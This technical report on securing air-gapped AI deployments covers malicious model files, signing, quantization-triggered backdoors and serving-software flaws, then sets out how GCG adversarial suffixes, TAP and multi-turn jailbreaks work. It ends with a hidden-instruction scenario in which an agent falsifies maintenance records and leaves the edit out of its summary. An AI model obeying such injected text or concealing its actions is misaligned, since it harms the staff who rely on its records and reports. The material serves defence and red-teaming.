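On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). That is about one repository in 650,000, but the scan counted only models in the GGUF format that were still online. Two of the five were "uncensored" models, which might appeal to an operator who wants fewer refusals.

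Some model files can run malicious code when loaded. PyTorch, the software most developers use for training, traditionally saves weights with pickle, Python's format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and these can include function calls. The calls normally create arrays of numbers, but an attacker can write a file that runs operating-system commands as soon as someone loads it.

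PyTorch has a setting, weights_only, that restricts which functions a file may call. It has failed at least once. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM* (2026) lists CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a crafted file run code with the setting switched on. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws.)

Safetensors, a newer format, avoids the problem because it cannot express function calls, so the loader has nothing to execute. Each file begins with a header that gives every matrix's name, shape and position, and the rest is raw numbers. The loader rejects the file unless the matrices listed in the header account for exactly the data that follows, which prevents anyone from appending a hidden program.

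A model whose weights are stored in a safetensors file can still come with other files that run harmful code. The model's configuration file may contain an entry called auto_map, which names Python files in the same folder that define the model's structure. Loading software runs those files if the user has switched on trust_remote_code. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model that worked this way, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Its code stole passwords and keys before the software read any weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no real victims. The code sent the stolen data back through Hugging Face, which would fail in an enclave, but code that runs the same way could delete files there or alter other models.

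Leaving trust_remote_code off should prevent this, but flaws in vLLM, a widely used serving program, made the setting unreliable. According to *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.14.0 ran a model's Python files at start-up without checking the setting. They did so even when the model came from a local folder, so an air gap gave no protection. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* describes a related flaw that lasted until version 0.18.0, in which two of vLLM's own files switched the setting on regardless of the user's choice. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944*, apparently about the same flaw, traces it to the code for two models, NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5, and calls it an incomplete fix of earlier flaws.

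An operator can avoid relying on the setting by choosing a model that the serving software already supports and then deleting every Python file and auto_map entry from the folder before packaging it.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash check is only as trustworthy as the hash the operator compares against. Someone who breaks into a repository can replace both the model and the hash posted beside it. Attackers breached one such site, Hugging Face, in July, as Fadilpašić reported in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (2026).

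A digital signature removes the need to trust the repository. The developer signs the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that list. An intruder who replaces the model cannot produce a valid new signature without also stealing the private key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard tool for signing models. It works with any file format and model size, and can sign a whole folder, including the tokenizer and configuration. The signature file contains a list of paths and hashes and a signature over that list. It also contains the details needed to check the signature, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The software first checks the signature and then recomputes the files' hashes, according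 to the package description of *model-signing 1.1.1*. Staff can repeat this inside the enclave if they have brought in the trusted keys or certificates separately from the model.

They also need to specify whose signature they expect, since an attacker can validly sign a malicious model under their own name. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or changed a file, then check for one IBM email identity. IBM still calls the feature experimental. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

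Converting or quantizing a model changes its hash, so the developer's signature no longer covers the result. Whoever does the work should verify the original, then sign a record of both files' hashes and the version and settings of the program used. Otherwise nobody can trace the file the enclave receives to the one the developer released.

In a proposal on GitHub, the developer ralphbean distinguishes this kind of record, called provenance, from a bill of materials, which lists a model's components, training datasets, base models and software dependencies. A bill of materials is most useful after delivery. When someone announces a flaw in vLLM, staff can search the lists for every machine that runs an affected version instead of inspecting each one. The training data entry is harder to rely on, because the recipient usually cannot check it against the weights. OpenSSF plans to add training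 data sources and other details to its signature format. A signature will prove who supplied those details, but they may still be wrong.

The same limit applies to the weights, since a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign a backdoored model like any other.

### Tokenizers and chat templates

The tokenizer converts text into the numbers a model processes, and converts the model's output back into text. Common tokenizer files can include rules that replace one string with another before the text is converted. An attacker could add a rule that replaces one ship's name with another in the model's input, while the documents on the analyst's screen stay correct. The file is readable text, so comparing it with the developer's copy would expose the extra rule.

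A chat template is a small program that combines the system prompt, the user's messages and markers into the text that the model receives. GGUF, a format popular for running models locally, stores the template inside the model file, while safetensors models usually have it in a separate file. In either case, the user never sees what the template adds.

The five models that Düzgün found belonged to two campaigns, and an air gap would affect them differently. In one, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template insert a false system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The download would fail in an enclave. In the other, called Mir2k, the attackers appended a Windows program to the model file after the last matrix, where loading software never reads. The template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run.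 The command extracted the program from the model file on the user's disk and started it, which requires no network. Mir2k's program was a remote-control tool that its owners could not have reached across an air gap, but a program that destroys data would work.

The Mir2k attackers also uploaded the models with the hidden program first and changed the templates later. An operator who had reviewed the original upload might have approved a small template change that activated the attack. Antivirus software missed the compressed version of the program, but a simpler check finds it. The file's header gives the point where the last matrix should end, and any data after that needs an explanation. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, runs this check and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights.

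### How quantization changes refusals

Quantization can weaken a model's refusals while its ordinary answers remain about as good as before. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and precision across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest fall was in Llama 3.2 1B, whose score for similarity to reference answers rose by 8 points.

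The damage depended heavily on the quantization method. GGUF files came in several precisions, while AWQ and GPTQ are four-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

| Method | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal, in points | Versions Kadadekar would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
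| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 56.8 | 4 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 51.4 | 5 |

An AI judge graded the refusals in the table, and the study's direct measure of refusal showed somewhat larger drops. "Four-bit" is too vague a description for an operator to approve. But the worst results came from very small models, so the damage could be smaller in an enclave that runs a much larger one.

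Examining the model's internals did not reliably predict the failures. Quantization barely changed the direction in the activations that abliteration removes. Its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 (1 means the same direction) in every quantized model that Kadadekar examined this way. The operator therefore has to give the quantized model harmful requests and count its refusals.

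Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found smaller changes in Qwen3-4B. Plain four-bit rounding raised its compliance with harmful requests from 14.67 to 19.00 per cent, and with requests to deceive someone from 42.67 to 53.67 per cent. With 300 prompts in each test, chance could explain the first rise but probably not the second. In a second test of harmful requests, with 426 prompts and a different judge, compliance rose from 35.92 to 44.13 per cent, which makes a real effect more likely. Because the same model's compliance before quantization differed so much between the two tests of harmful requests, an operator must use the same test before and after quantization.

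Eight-bit rounding and AWQ slightly reduced harmful compliance in this study, and both raised deception by less than five points. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, four-bit rounding raised harmful compliance by 21 points, but 42 per cent of the answers had become repetitive nonsense. Some of that increase therefore came from a broken model that could no longer refuse coherently.

An attacker can also design a model to turn harmful when someone quantizes it. Agnihotri and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations by Egashira and others. Suppose quantization rounds each weight to the nearest whole number, so that everything between 2.5 and 3.5 becomes 3. The attacker first trains a model that misbehaves after rounding, then adjusts its full-precision weights, without changing what they round to, until the unrounded model behaves well. The operator tests the unrounded model, finds nothing wrong, and then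 creates the harmful version by quantizing it. Quantizing in-house protects against a dishonest contractor but not against this attack, so the safety tests and backdoor scans have to cover the exact file that will run.

### Flaws in serving software

Serving software can have flaws even when the model is safe, and a malicious model file can exploit them. In April 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published CVE-2026-5760, a flaw in the serving program SGLang. SGLang normally uses chat templates to arrange text, but one of its functions ran them without a sandbox, so Python code in a template could run. An attacker could put such code in a GGUF model file. Once someone loaded the file, the code would run when a request reached the reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance. Retrieval systems routinely use that function, so an analyst's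 ordinary search could trigger the attack inside an enclave.

CERT/CC recommended using a sandboxed version of the template software but got no response from SGLang's maintainers before publication. The maintainers merged a fix nine days later, and Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists every version before 0.5.11 as affected.

On 8 November 2026, an intruder used an SGLang flaw to run code on a NEAR AI server, then reached account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents, according to the company's *Security Incident Report* (2026). The server processed confidential requests in a trusted execution environment, hardware protection that keeps data private even from the machine's owner. The protection did not help because the vulnerable software handled the requests inside that environment. NEAR AI reported the next day that it had fixed all its servers. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit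 Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted that the company had not named the affected versions, so other operators could not tell whether they had the same flaw.

Several recent flaws would let an ordinary user gain much of an administrator's power:

- In vLLM 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1, anyone who could send requests to the affected interface could crash the server and possibly run code on it, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*.
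- In llama.cpp, another serving program, builds from b11450 until b12658 let anyone who could reach its remote-processing server write to its memory without logging in. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) rates the flaw critical.
- In vLLM 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1, an invalid image produced an error message that revealed a memory address. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that this cut the guesses an attacker needed from about 4 billion to eight, after which a second flaw in image processing could run code.

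An air gap changes the risk from the image flaw. An outsider could get a malicious image into an imported document but would not see the error message, so the attack would probably still fail. A user inside the air gap could read the message and continue the attack.

### Patching across the gap

An operator of vLLM that wanted every fix in 2026 had to keep importing new versions. It needed 0.14.0 in January and 0.18.0 in March to fix flaws in loading model code, then 0.22.0 in June to fix a flaw that removed a security check when Python ran in its optimised mode (NVD, *CVE-2026-41523*). Version 0.25.0 followed in October to stop attackers from exhausting the server's memory (Ferris, *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, 2026).

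Suppose an enclave imports software on the first day of each quarter. If it accepts each new release without testing, it spends 146 days of 2026 running a version of vLLM in which at least one of these four flaws is publicly known. If staff test every release for 30 days first, some fixes miss the next transfer and the total rises to 320 days. Not every site would be vulnerable to all four, since the June flaw requires an unusual Python setting and the October flaw involves a particular model family.

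Operators who buy a packaged version may wait longer. Red Hat, which sells one, was still adding advisories for the March flaw on 10 July, according to NVD's change history.

More frequent transfers shorten the delay but create more chances to bring in something malicious. If each import had a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, a figure invented for illustration, four a year would give a 2 per cent annual risk and weekly imports about 23 per cent. This assumes that every import is equally risky, but a large quarterly import probably carries more risk than a small weekly one. Still, it makes sense to move serving software separately from weights, because most software fixes are small, while the much larger weights rarely need to change for a security patch. Staff should rerun the fixed set of test prompts after a software update too, because a new version may assemble prompts or round numbers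 differently.

A warning can reach an air-gapped site much sooner than a patch because it is only a page of text. In October 2026, a flaw in LMCache, which stores a model's intermediate calculations for reuse, had no patch. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), attackers could exploit it only if the LMCache server was listening on an address that other machines could reach. Administrators could prevent this by changing a setting. Wiz similarly suggests blocking access to SGLang's reranking function until SGLang can be updated, although that would disable part of some search systems.

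An isolated site therefore needs someone outside who reads security notices every day and can pass them in quickly, regardless of the software update schedule. A working exploit for the SGLang template flaw is public, so the red team can run it on a test server before and after applying the workaround to confirm that the workaround blocks it.

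## Adversarial suffixes and other attacks through the prompt

An attacker may be able to manipulate a model with text alone, even when the server is fully patched and nobody has tampered with the model. An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker adds to a request to make the model more likely to give an answer it would otherwise refuse. The string often looks like gibberish, and the attacker can find it by automated search on a private copy of the model. A 20-token suffix fits on a scrap of paper, so any user can carry one into the air-gapped site, and an outsider can hide one in a document that staff import.

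### How greedy coordinate gradient works

Most research on suffixes builds on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Before GCG, people wrote most successful jailbreaks by hand, and automated searches seldom worked against models with safety training.

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin with a phrase of agreement, rather than a particular forbidden answer, because a model that has started to comply usually continues. The phrase should also repeat the request, because if the target were only the word "Sure", the search might find a suffix that makes the model ignore the question and tell a joke.

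Suppose a tester has told a model not to write poems and wants its answer to begin "Sure, here is a poem about rain". The search tries to minimise the loss

L = −log p(target | prompt, suffix)

where p is the probability that the model writes exactly that opening after reading the prompt and the suffix. Because the model writes one token at a time, p is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If the target had three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8, p would be 0.008 and L would be 4.83. A better suffix that raised the first probability to 0.10 would raise p to 0.04 and lower L to 3.22.

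The search starts from 20 placeholder tokens and repeats four steps:

1. Use the gradient to estimate, at each of the 20 positions, how much every possible replacement token would change L.
2. Shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of those swaps at random and run the model on each resulting suffix to measure its true L.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest L.

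The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and swapping one token for another is a large one. Without the shortlist, testing every single-token swap with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take 640,000 runs of the model per step.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps of 512 evaluations each, so one search took 256,000 evaluations, plus 500 gradient calculations. This takes a modest amount of computing time on a private copy of a small model. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran a search of similar size, 800 steps with 256 candidates each, against models with 4 billion parameters. It took about an hour and a half on one NVIDIA H200 processor, and would take longer on a larger model.

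Gradients may matter less to GCG than its name suggests. When Hofer and colleagues chose replacement tokens at random instead of using the gradient, attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for GCG. They tested only one small model on two groups of tasks. If the result holds more widely, the main advantage attackers gain from published weights is unlimited private attempts, and hiding the gradients would do very little to protect a model.

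### Suffixes for one request and for many

An attacker can make a suffix for a single request or look for a universal one that works on many. To find a universal suffix, GCG sums the losses for several requests, starting with one and adding the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones.

Zou and colleagues found that suffixes made separately for each of 100 harmful requests worked on 56 per cent of them against Llama 2 7B. A single universal suffix, made using 25 requests, worked on 84 per cent of 100 new requests, even though it wasn't tailored to them. It may have done better because working on many requests at once keeps the search from getting stuck on a string that suits only one.

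*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a suffix can be universal, meaning it works across many requests, even when the attacker made it with one model and one request. A red team that finds a working suffix should therefore try it on unrelated requests before recording it as an isolated failure. In an enclave, a universal suffix is more serious than one that works on a single request, because one person could prepare it outside and share it with colleagues who have no technical skill.

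### Transfer to other models

An attacker who doesn't know which model an enclave runs must rely on a suffix made on one model working on another. In an early test, Zou and colleagues made suffixes on small open models and tried several of them on each request. At least one worked on 86.6 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9 per cent of requests to GPT-4, but on only 2.1 per cent for Claude 2. The open models had been trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why OpenAI's models were more vulnerable. Longer searches did not always help, because after a point the suffixes fitted the source models more closely and transferred less well.

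Hofer and colleagues tested transfer again in June 2026, using AI agents that handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace messages. They placed 15 optimised tokens before a hostile instruction and 15 after it, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried the instruction out. They optimised the tokens on Qwen3-4B and tested them unchanged on seven other models.

| Model attacked | Success of strings made for one task | Success of universal strings |
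|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the source | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% each | Under 2% each |

The strings kept a success rate of 22 to 36 per cent within the Qwen family and mostly failed outside it. The researchers used only tasks where the strings had worked at least some of the time on Qwen3-4B. This makes transfer look better than it would for an untested string, but an attacker with a private copy of the model would also discard the strings that failed.

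Suffixes can still transfer between model families. The models outside the Qwen family were all proprietary, and most were probably much larger than the source model, so they may have resisted more because of their own training than because they differed from Qwen. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested transfer among five open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters. Suffixes made on the other four models worked on 39 to 59 per cent of requests to Mistral 7B, but on none of the requests to Llama 2 7B. An operator therefore cannot rely on an unusual choice of model for protection, because a suffix made on an unrelated model may still work if the chosen model is weak.

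### Transfer to a fine-tuned copy

The Qwen results do not show what would happen to an agency's own fine-tuned model, because Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B have entirely different weights, whereas a fine-tuned copy starts from the weights the attacker has. Tan and colleagues tested this case on eight base models, including Llama 2 7B, with 7 to 13 billion parameters and five fine-tuned versions each. Ordinary GCG suffixes made on the base model succeeded against the fine-tuned versions 9 to 40 per cent of the time on average, depending on the base model. Their own attack succeeded 63 to 89 per cent of the time.

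To build the stronger attack, the attacker fine-tunes several copies of the base model on whatever data is available, then collects prompts that jailbreak the base model and records which of them also jailbreak the copies. The attacker uses these records to train a simple classifier that predicts, from the base model's activations, whether a prompt will transfer. For Llama 2 7B, the classifier was right at least about 75 per cent of the time from roughly the fifteenth layer on, even when it had to predict transfer to a copy trained on mathematics and the other copies were not. The search then favours prompts whose activations resemble those of the prompts that transferred.

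The attacker therefore doesn't need the agency's training data, though the agency's tuning might change the model more than the public datasets in these tests did. When Tan and colleagues added a round of training on human preferences after fine-tuning, the success rate fell by only 5 to 13 points.

A red team can imitate an outsider by searching for adversarial suffixes on the public base model and testing them on the agency's version. It should also run the search directly on the agency's version, to see what an insider who had copied the tuned weights could do.

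### Where the added tokens go

Most tests put the optimised tokens at the end of the request, which is not always the best place for an attacker. Eddoubi and colleagues adapted GCG to put them at the beginning. On Qwen2.5 7B this raised the attack's success rate from 45 to 60 per cent, but on Mistral 7B it lowered the rate from 94 to 71 per cent.

Moving a finished string can also help the attacker. Suffixes made on Llama 2 worked on 24 per cent of requests to Vicuna 7B when they stayed at the end, and on 73 per cent when the attacker could try both positions. Part of any such gain comes from having two tries instead of one, but a tester who uses only one position would miss all of it.

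In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took 50 harmful requests and tried five adversarial tokens in every gap between words, running a short search at each. On Llama 2 7B, the end of the request was never the best position. They then spread 20 tokens over several gaps, favouring those that drew the most attention from the model. This raised GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 52 to 80 per cent and cut the average number of steps before a success from 138 to 41, but the success rate did not change on Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5. The method seems to help most against models that resist ordinary suffixes, which are the models an operator is likely to prefer.

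### Universal suffixes against a decision model

An attacker can defeat a small model that screens or sorts an enclave's documents just by changing its decision. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) describes an attack on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Jev's weights are not public, so the researchers could not use GCG. Their program repeatedly made small word-level changes to a suffix and kept the versions that moved Jev's probabilities furthest.

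Standard injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, changed none of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 tests. The search changed 58 of 180 confident, correct answers. Each search had a limit of 2,000 queries, which took about two minutes, and the number of successes was still rising at that limit.

The researchers then searched for universal suffixes, using ten documents to find one suffix for each of nine collections, which included news stories, patents and court cases. Together the nine suffixes flipped 114 of 264 documents not used in the search, or 43 per cent. The rate ranged from 10 per cent for news stories and paper abstracts to 67 per cent for patents. A neutral note of the kind a person might add flipped none.

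Some suffixes also worked on other tasks. The suffix found on full-length scientific papers flipped 90 to 100 per cent of the documents in five other collections, although each collection had a different question. This was the most extreme case, and the average over all 72 pairings was 18 per cent.

None of the suffixes gave Jev an order, so a filter that looks for commands would probably miss them. Warning Jev that the text was untrusted did not reduce the effect of five of the nine suffixes. The effect depended heavily on exact wording, and when the researchers removed or rearranged parts of the suffixes, the altered versions flipped at most 4 per cent of documents. Rewording imported text before the screening model reads it might therefore help, though the researchers did not test this as a defence.

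An operator can make this kind of search harder by hiding the screening model's probabilities from users, but that won't stop an outsider who has a private copy of an open-weight screening model.

### Attacks in ordinary language

Rewording a request by hand often works when a suffix fails. When GCG suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, a member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewriting each one and got the model to comply with nearly all of them. The skill is in adapting the wording to the model, since well-known jailbreaks become less effective over time. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the average success rate of DAN, a famous role-playing prompt, never exceeded 9 per cent.

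Tree of attacks with pruning (TAP) is an automated rewriting method in which one model writes several versions of an attack, a second scores the target's responses, and the first develops the most promising versions further. Hofer and colleagues found that universal attacks from TAP succeeded against Qwen3-4B 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with 24.1 per cent for GCG. Each search took about 2.4 hours with TAP and about 22 with GCG. Many of the successful attacks were worded like official notices with authority over the agent.

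TAP's success depends heavily on the model that writes its attacks. When GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks instead of GPT-5, the success rate of universal attacks on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2 to 10.7 per cent. A red team inside an enclave may have only the local model to write its attacks, while an outside attacker can use the best model on the market. This is another reason for the team to rehearse on a copy outside the enclave.

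A multi-turn attack spreads the request over a conversation in which each message may look acceptable by itself. The attacker might begin with harmless questions and move gradually towards the forbidden subject, or ask for the parts of an answer separately and combine them. If the model refuses, the attacker can give a new reason for asking.

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) at the networking company Cisco tested eight open-weight models. Single-message attacks succeeded 6 to 22 per cent of the time and multi-turn attacks 26 to 93 per cent. Single-message tests alone would not have distinguished Microsoft's Phi-4 from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, because those attacks succeeded 6.35 per cent of the time against both. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time against Phi-4 and 40 per cent against GPT-OSS-20b.

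Cisco sells products that protect against such attacks, and a language model graded the answers. A conversation also gives the attacker several attempts, which explains some of the gap. Even so, the increase for most of the models is too large to dismiss, and staff normally hold conversations with a chatbot.

A suffix test covers only one kind of single-message attack. A model could pass because its developer trained it to ignore gibberish, yet still comply with harmful requests from a patient user who writes normal sentences. A red team should use human testers, automated rewriting and long conversations as well as suffixes, and let each attacker see the model's replies and change approach. The team should also test in the languages staff use and on the subjects they ask about.

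### Perplexity filters

Because GCG usually produces gibberish, a filter can look for text that a language model finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of each token given those before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A string whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 50,000 has a perplexity of 50,000.

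The filter has to check short stretches of text separately. If 20 such improbable tokens are hidden in a 2,000-token document whose perplexity is otherwise 20, the perplexity of the whole document rises only to about 21.6. But checking short stretches causes false alarms, because serial numbers, map coordinates and computer code are also hard to predict. An operator should set the threshold using its own documents rather than ordinary prose.

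The filter works well against gibberish. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, it stopped every attack by GCG and three related methods, even when the attacks spread their tokens through the request. It had no effect on Tan and colleagues' attack in any of the four model families tested, because that search starts from readable phrases and makes small edits. TAP also writes readable text. A perplexity filter takes little compute and is worth having, but it mostly forces attackers to use other methods, some of which work better than GCG.

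### Other defences and adversarial training

Some defences assume that the hostile tokens come last. One version of erase-and-check removes tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety check on each shortened version. If the suffix was hiding a harmful request, the check can detect the request once enough of the suffix is gone. In tests by Jeong and colleagues, this cut GCG's success rate to zero, but the attack succeeded 52 per cent of the time when they spread the tokens through the prompt. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, did not depend on the position of the tokens and limited both versions of the attack to a 16 per cent success rate.

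A developer can also use adversarial training to make the model itself more resistant, but this takes a lot of computation with GCG, since every training example could need thousands of evaluations. Latent adversarial training takes less because it changes the model's activations directly instead of searching for words. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generating the attacks still takes about two-thirds of the computation.

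He and colleagues studied models that classify text, so their work is most relevant to an enclave's screening model. They reduced the computation per training step by an average of 29.6 per cent, but lost some robustness. They also found that correcting activations only at the last token did not work, because the model's attention carries the effect of earlier hostile tokens forward. The correction has to cover a longer stretch of text and act in the early or middle layers.

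Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks like those used in training, so a new kind of attack may still succeed. Tan and colleagues tried a related defence called circuit breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. On fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, the defence reduced their attack's success rate only from 69.6 to 54.6 per cent.

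Defences often look strong in the paper that introduces them because the attacks in the tests were not designed to get around them. Chang and colleagues cite work by Milad Nasr and others on 12 published defences. In that work, fixed attacks often had success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. An operator's red team should therefore know which filters are in place and have time to design attacks around them. An ordinary user can learn much of the same information by noting which prompts the system rejects.

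### Who decides that an attack worked

Early GCG studies often graded answers by searching for refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists the strings it used, which include "I'm sorry", "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of them. This rule counts a page of nonsense as a success and full instructions for a crime as a failure if they mention that the crime is illegal.

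Newer graders disagree with one another too. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated graders and one human the same 1,040 answers from GCG attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3. The human counted 4.2 per cent of Llama 2's answers and 5.0 per cent of Llama 3's as successful attacks, while the automated graders' figures ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent.

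Choosing a different grader could reverse the ranking of Llama 2 and Llama 3. A classifier from the HarmBench test suite found more successful attacks on Llama 2, mainly because it missed fake news and other misinformation from Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool found more on Llama 3, but many of the answers it flagged were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. With one grader that scored answers from 1 to 5, raising the threshold for a successful attack from 3 to 5 lowered the success rate from 4.6 to 1.3 per cent.

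Grading errors can also weaken the attack. Jeong and colleagues stopped each search as soon as GPT-4 judged an answer harmful, then checked the answers by hand. Some searches had stopped too early, with an answer that was not really harmful. Switching on a defence sometimes raised the measured success rate, because the defence blocked these weak attacks and the search went on to find stronger ones.

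Software can check what an agent did, such as whether it sent an email or moved money. Hofer and colleagues compared such checks with the judgments of the language model that guided TAP's search against Qwen3-4B. Only 52 per cent of the attacks that the judging model rated successful had worked. A red team that tests an agent should inspect the files and records afterwards instead of relying on another model's judgment.

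The table shows how widely results can differ for the same basic attack on the same model, Llama 2 7B.

| Study | Requests and suffixes | Grader | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 100 requests, one suffix for each | Refusal phrases, with human judgement where needed | 56% |
| Zou and colleagues | 100 new requests, one universal suffix | The same | 84% |
| Jeong and colleagues | 50 requests, one suffix for each | Refusal phrases, GPT-4 and a manual check | 52% |
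| Eddoubi and colleagues | 100 requests, one suffix for each | GPT-4 | 40% |
| Wan and colleagues | 520 requests | One human | 4.2% |

All five rows use requests from the AdvBench collection. The selection of requests, the details of the search and the grader could each explain part of the difference. Before testing, the operator should write down what counts as harm in its own work, have staff grade a sample of answers by hand, and choose the automated grader that agrees best with their grades.

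### Attack budgets and repeated attempts

A test report should state how many steps each search ran, how many candidates it tried per step, how often it restarted and how many times the tester sent the finished prompt. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work later. A prompt with a 1 per cent chance of working on each independent try has about a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 tries.

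By the same arithmetic, it is hard to prove that a model is safe against a persistent user. The chance of any success in 100 tries stays below 5 per cent only if the success rate per try is below about 0.05 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need about 5,800 independent tries without a success.

Real attempts are seldom independent, and some requests succeed much more easily than others. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on GPT-5, universal attacks from TAP succeeded in 4.7 per cent of runs but worked at least once on 30 per cent of the tasks. They ran four different attacks on each task, six times each. If all 24 runs had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacks would have worked at least once on more than two-thirds of the tasks. The successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of tasks. An attacker needs only one of those tasks, but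 readers can't identify them from a report that gives only the average.

The operator of an air-gapped system can limit attempts more easily than a public service can, because users cannot open new accounts. If the system alerts a security officer after five refusals on the same subject, an attacker with a 1 per cent chance per try has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding before the alert. Limiting attempts helps much less against a user who has already tested the prompt on a copy of the model at home.

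## Instructions hidden in imported documents

An outsider without an account can attack an enclave's model if staff import a document that contains the attack. When text in the document makes an AI agent do something its user did not ask for, this is called agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection.

### From an imported report to a false record

Suppose a navy's maintenance office runs an agent that can search a document store, edit the maintenance database and send internal email. A trade publisher releases a report on pump failures, to which an attacker on its staff has added a paragraph in white type on a white page.

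1. A clerk scans the file for malware, finds none and carries it across the air gap. The hash matches, because the publisher's own copy contains the paragraph.
2. The import software extracts the text for the search index. It ignores colour, so the hidden paragraph becomes ordinary text.
3. Three weeks later, an engineer asks the agent to check recent reports on one pump and update its inspection interval if necessary. The paragraph names that pump, so the search software adds it to the agent's prompt.
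4. According to the paragraph, the manufacturer has extended the interval from 6 months to 36, and assistants should apply the change to every ship and leave it out of their summaries. The agent's next output is a request to edit the database.
5. The software around the model makes the edit, because the agent's account has permission. The engineer reads a summary that mentions nothing unusual.

The attack works because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Hofer and colleagues point out that only markers separate the operator's instructions, the user's request and the text that tools return. The model processes all three through the same mechanism. Training makes it likely that the model will treat them differently, but doesn't guarantee it.

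The wording of a hidden instruction also matters. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, blunt claims of authority often hijacked the small Qwen3-4B model at the first attempt but mostly failed against GPT-5. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 fitted the task the user had already set. The paragraph about the pump also fits the user's task, since the engineer had asked about inspection intervals.

### Tools that do harm without internet access

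CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports tests of five attacker tasks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, has since changed its name, and its work includes assessing foreign models for backdoors, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*.

The table shows how an air gap would affect each task.

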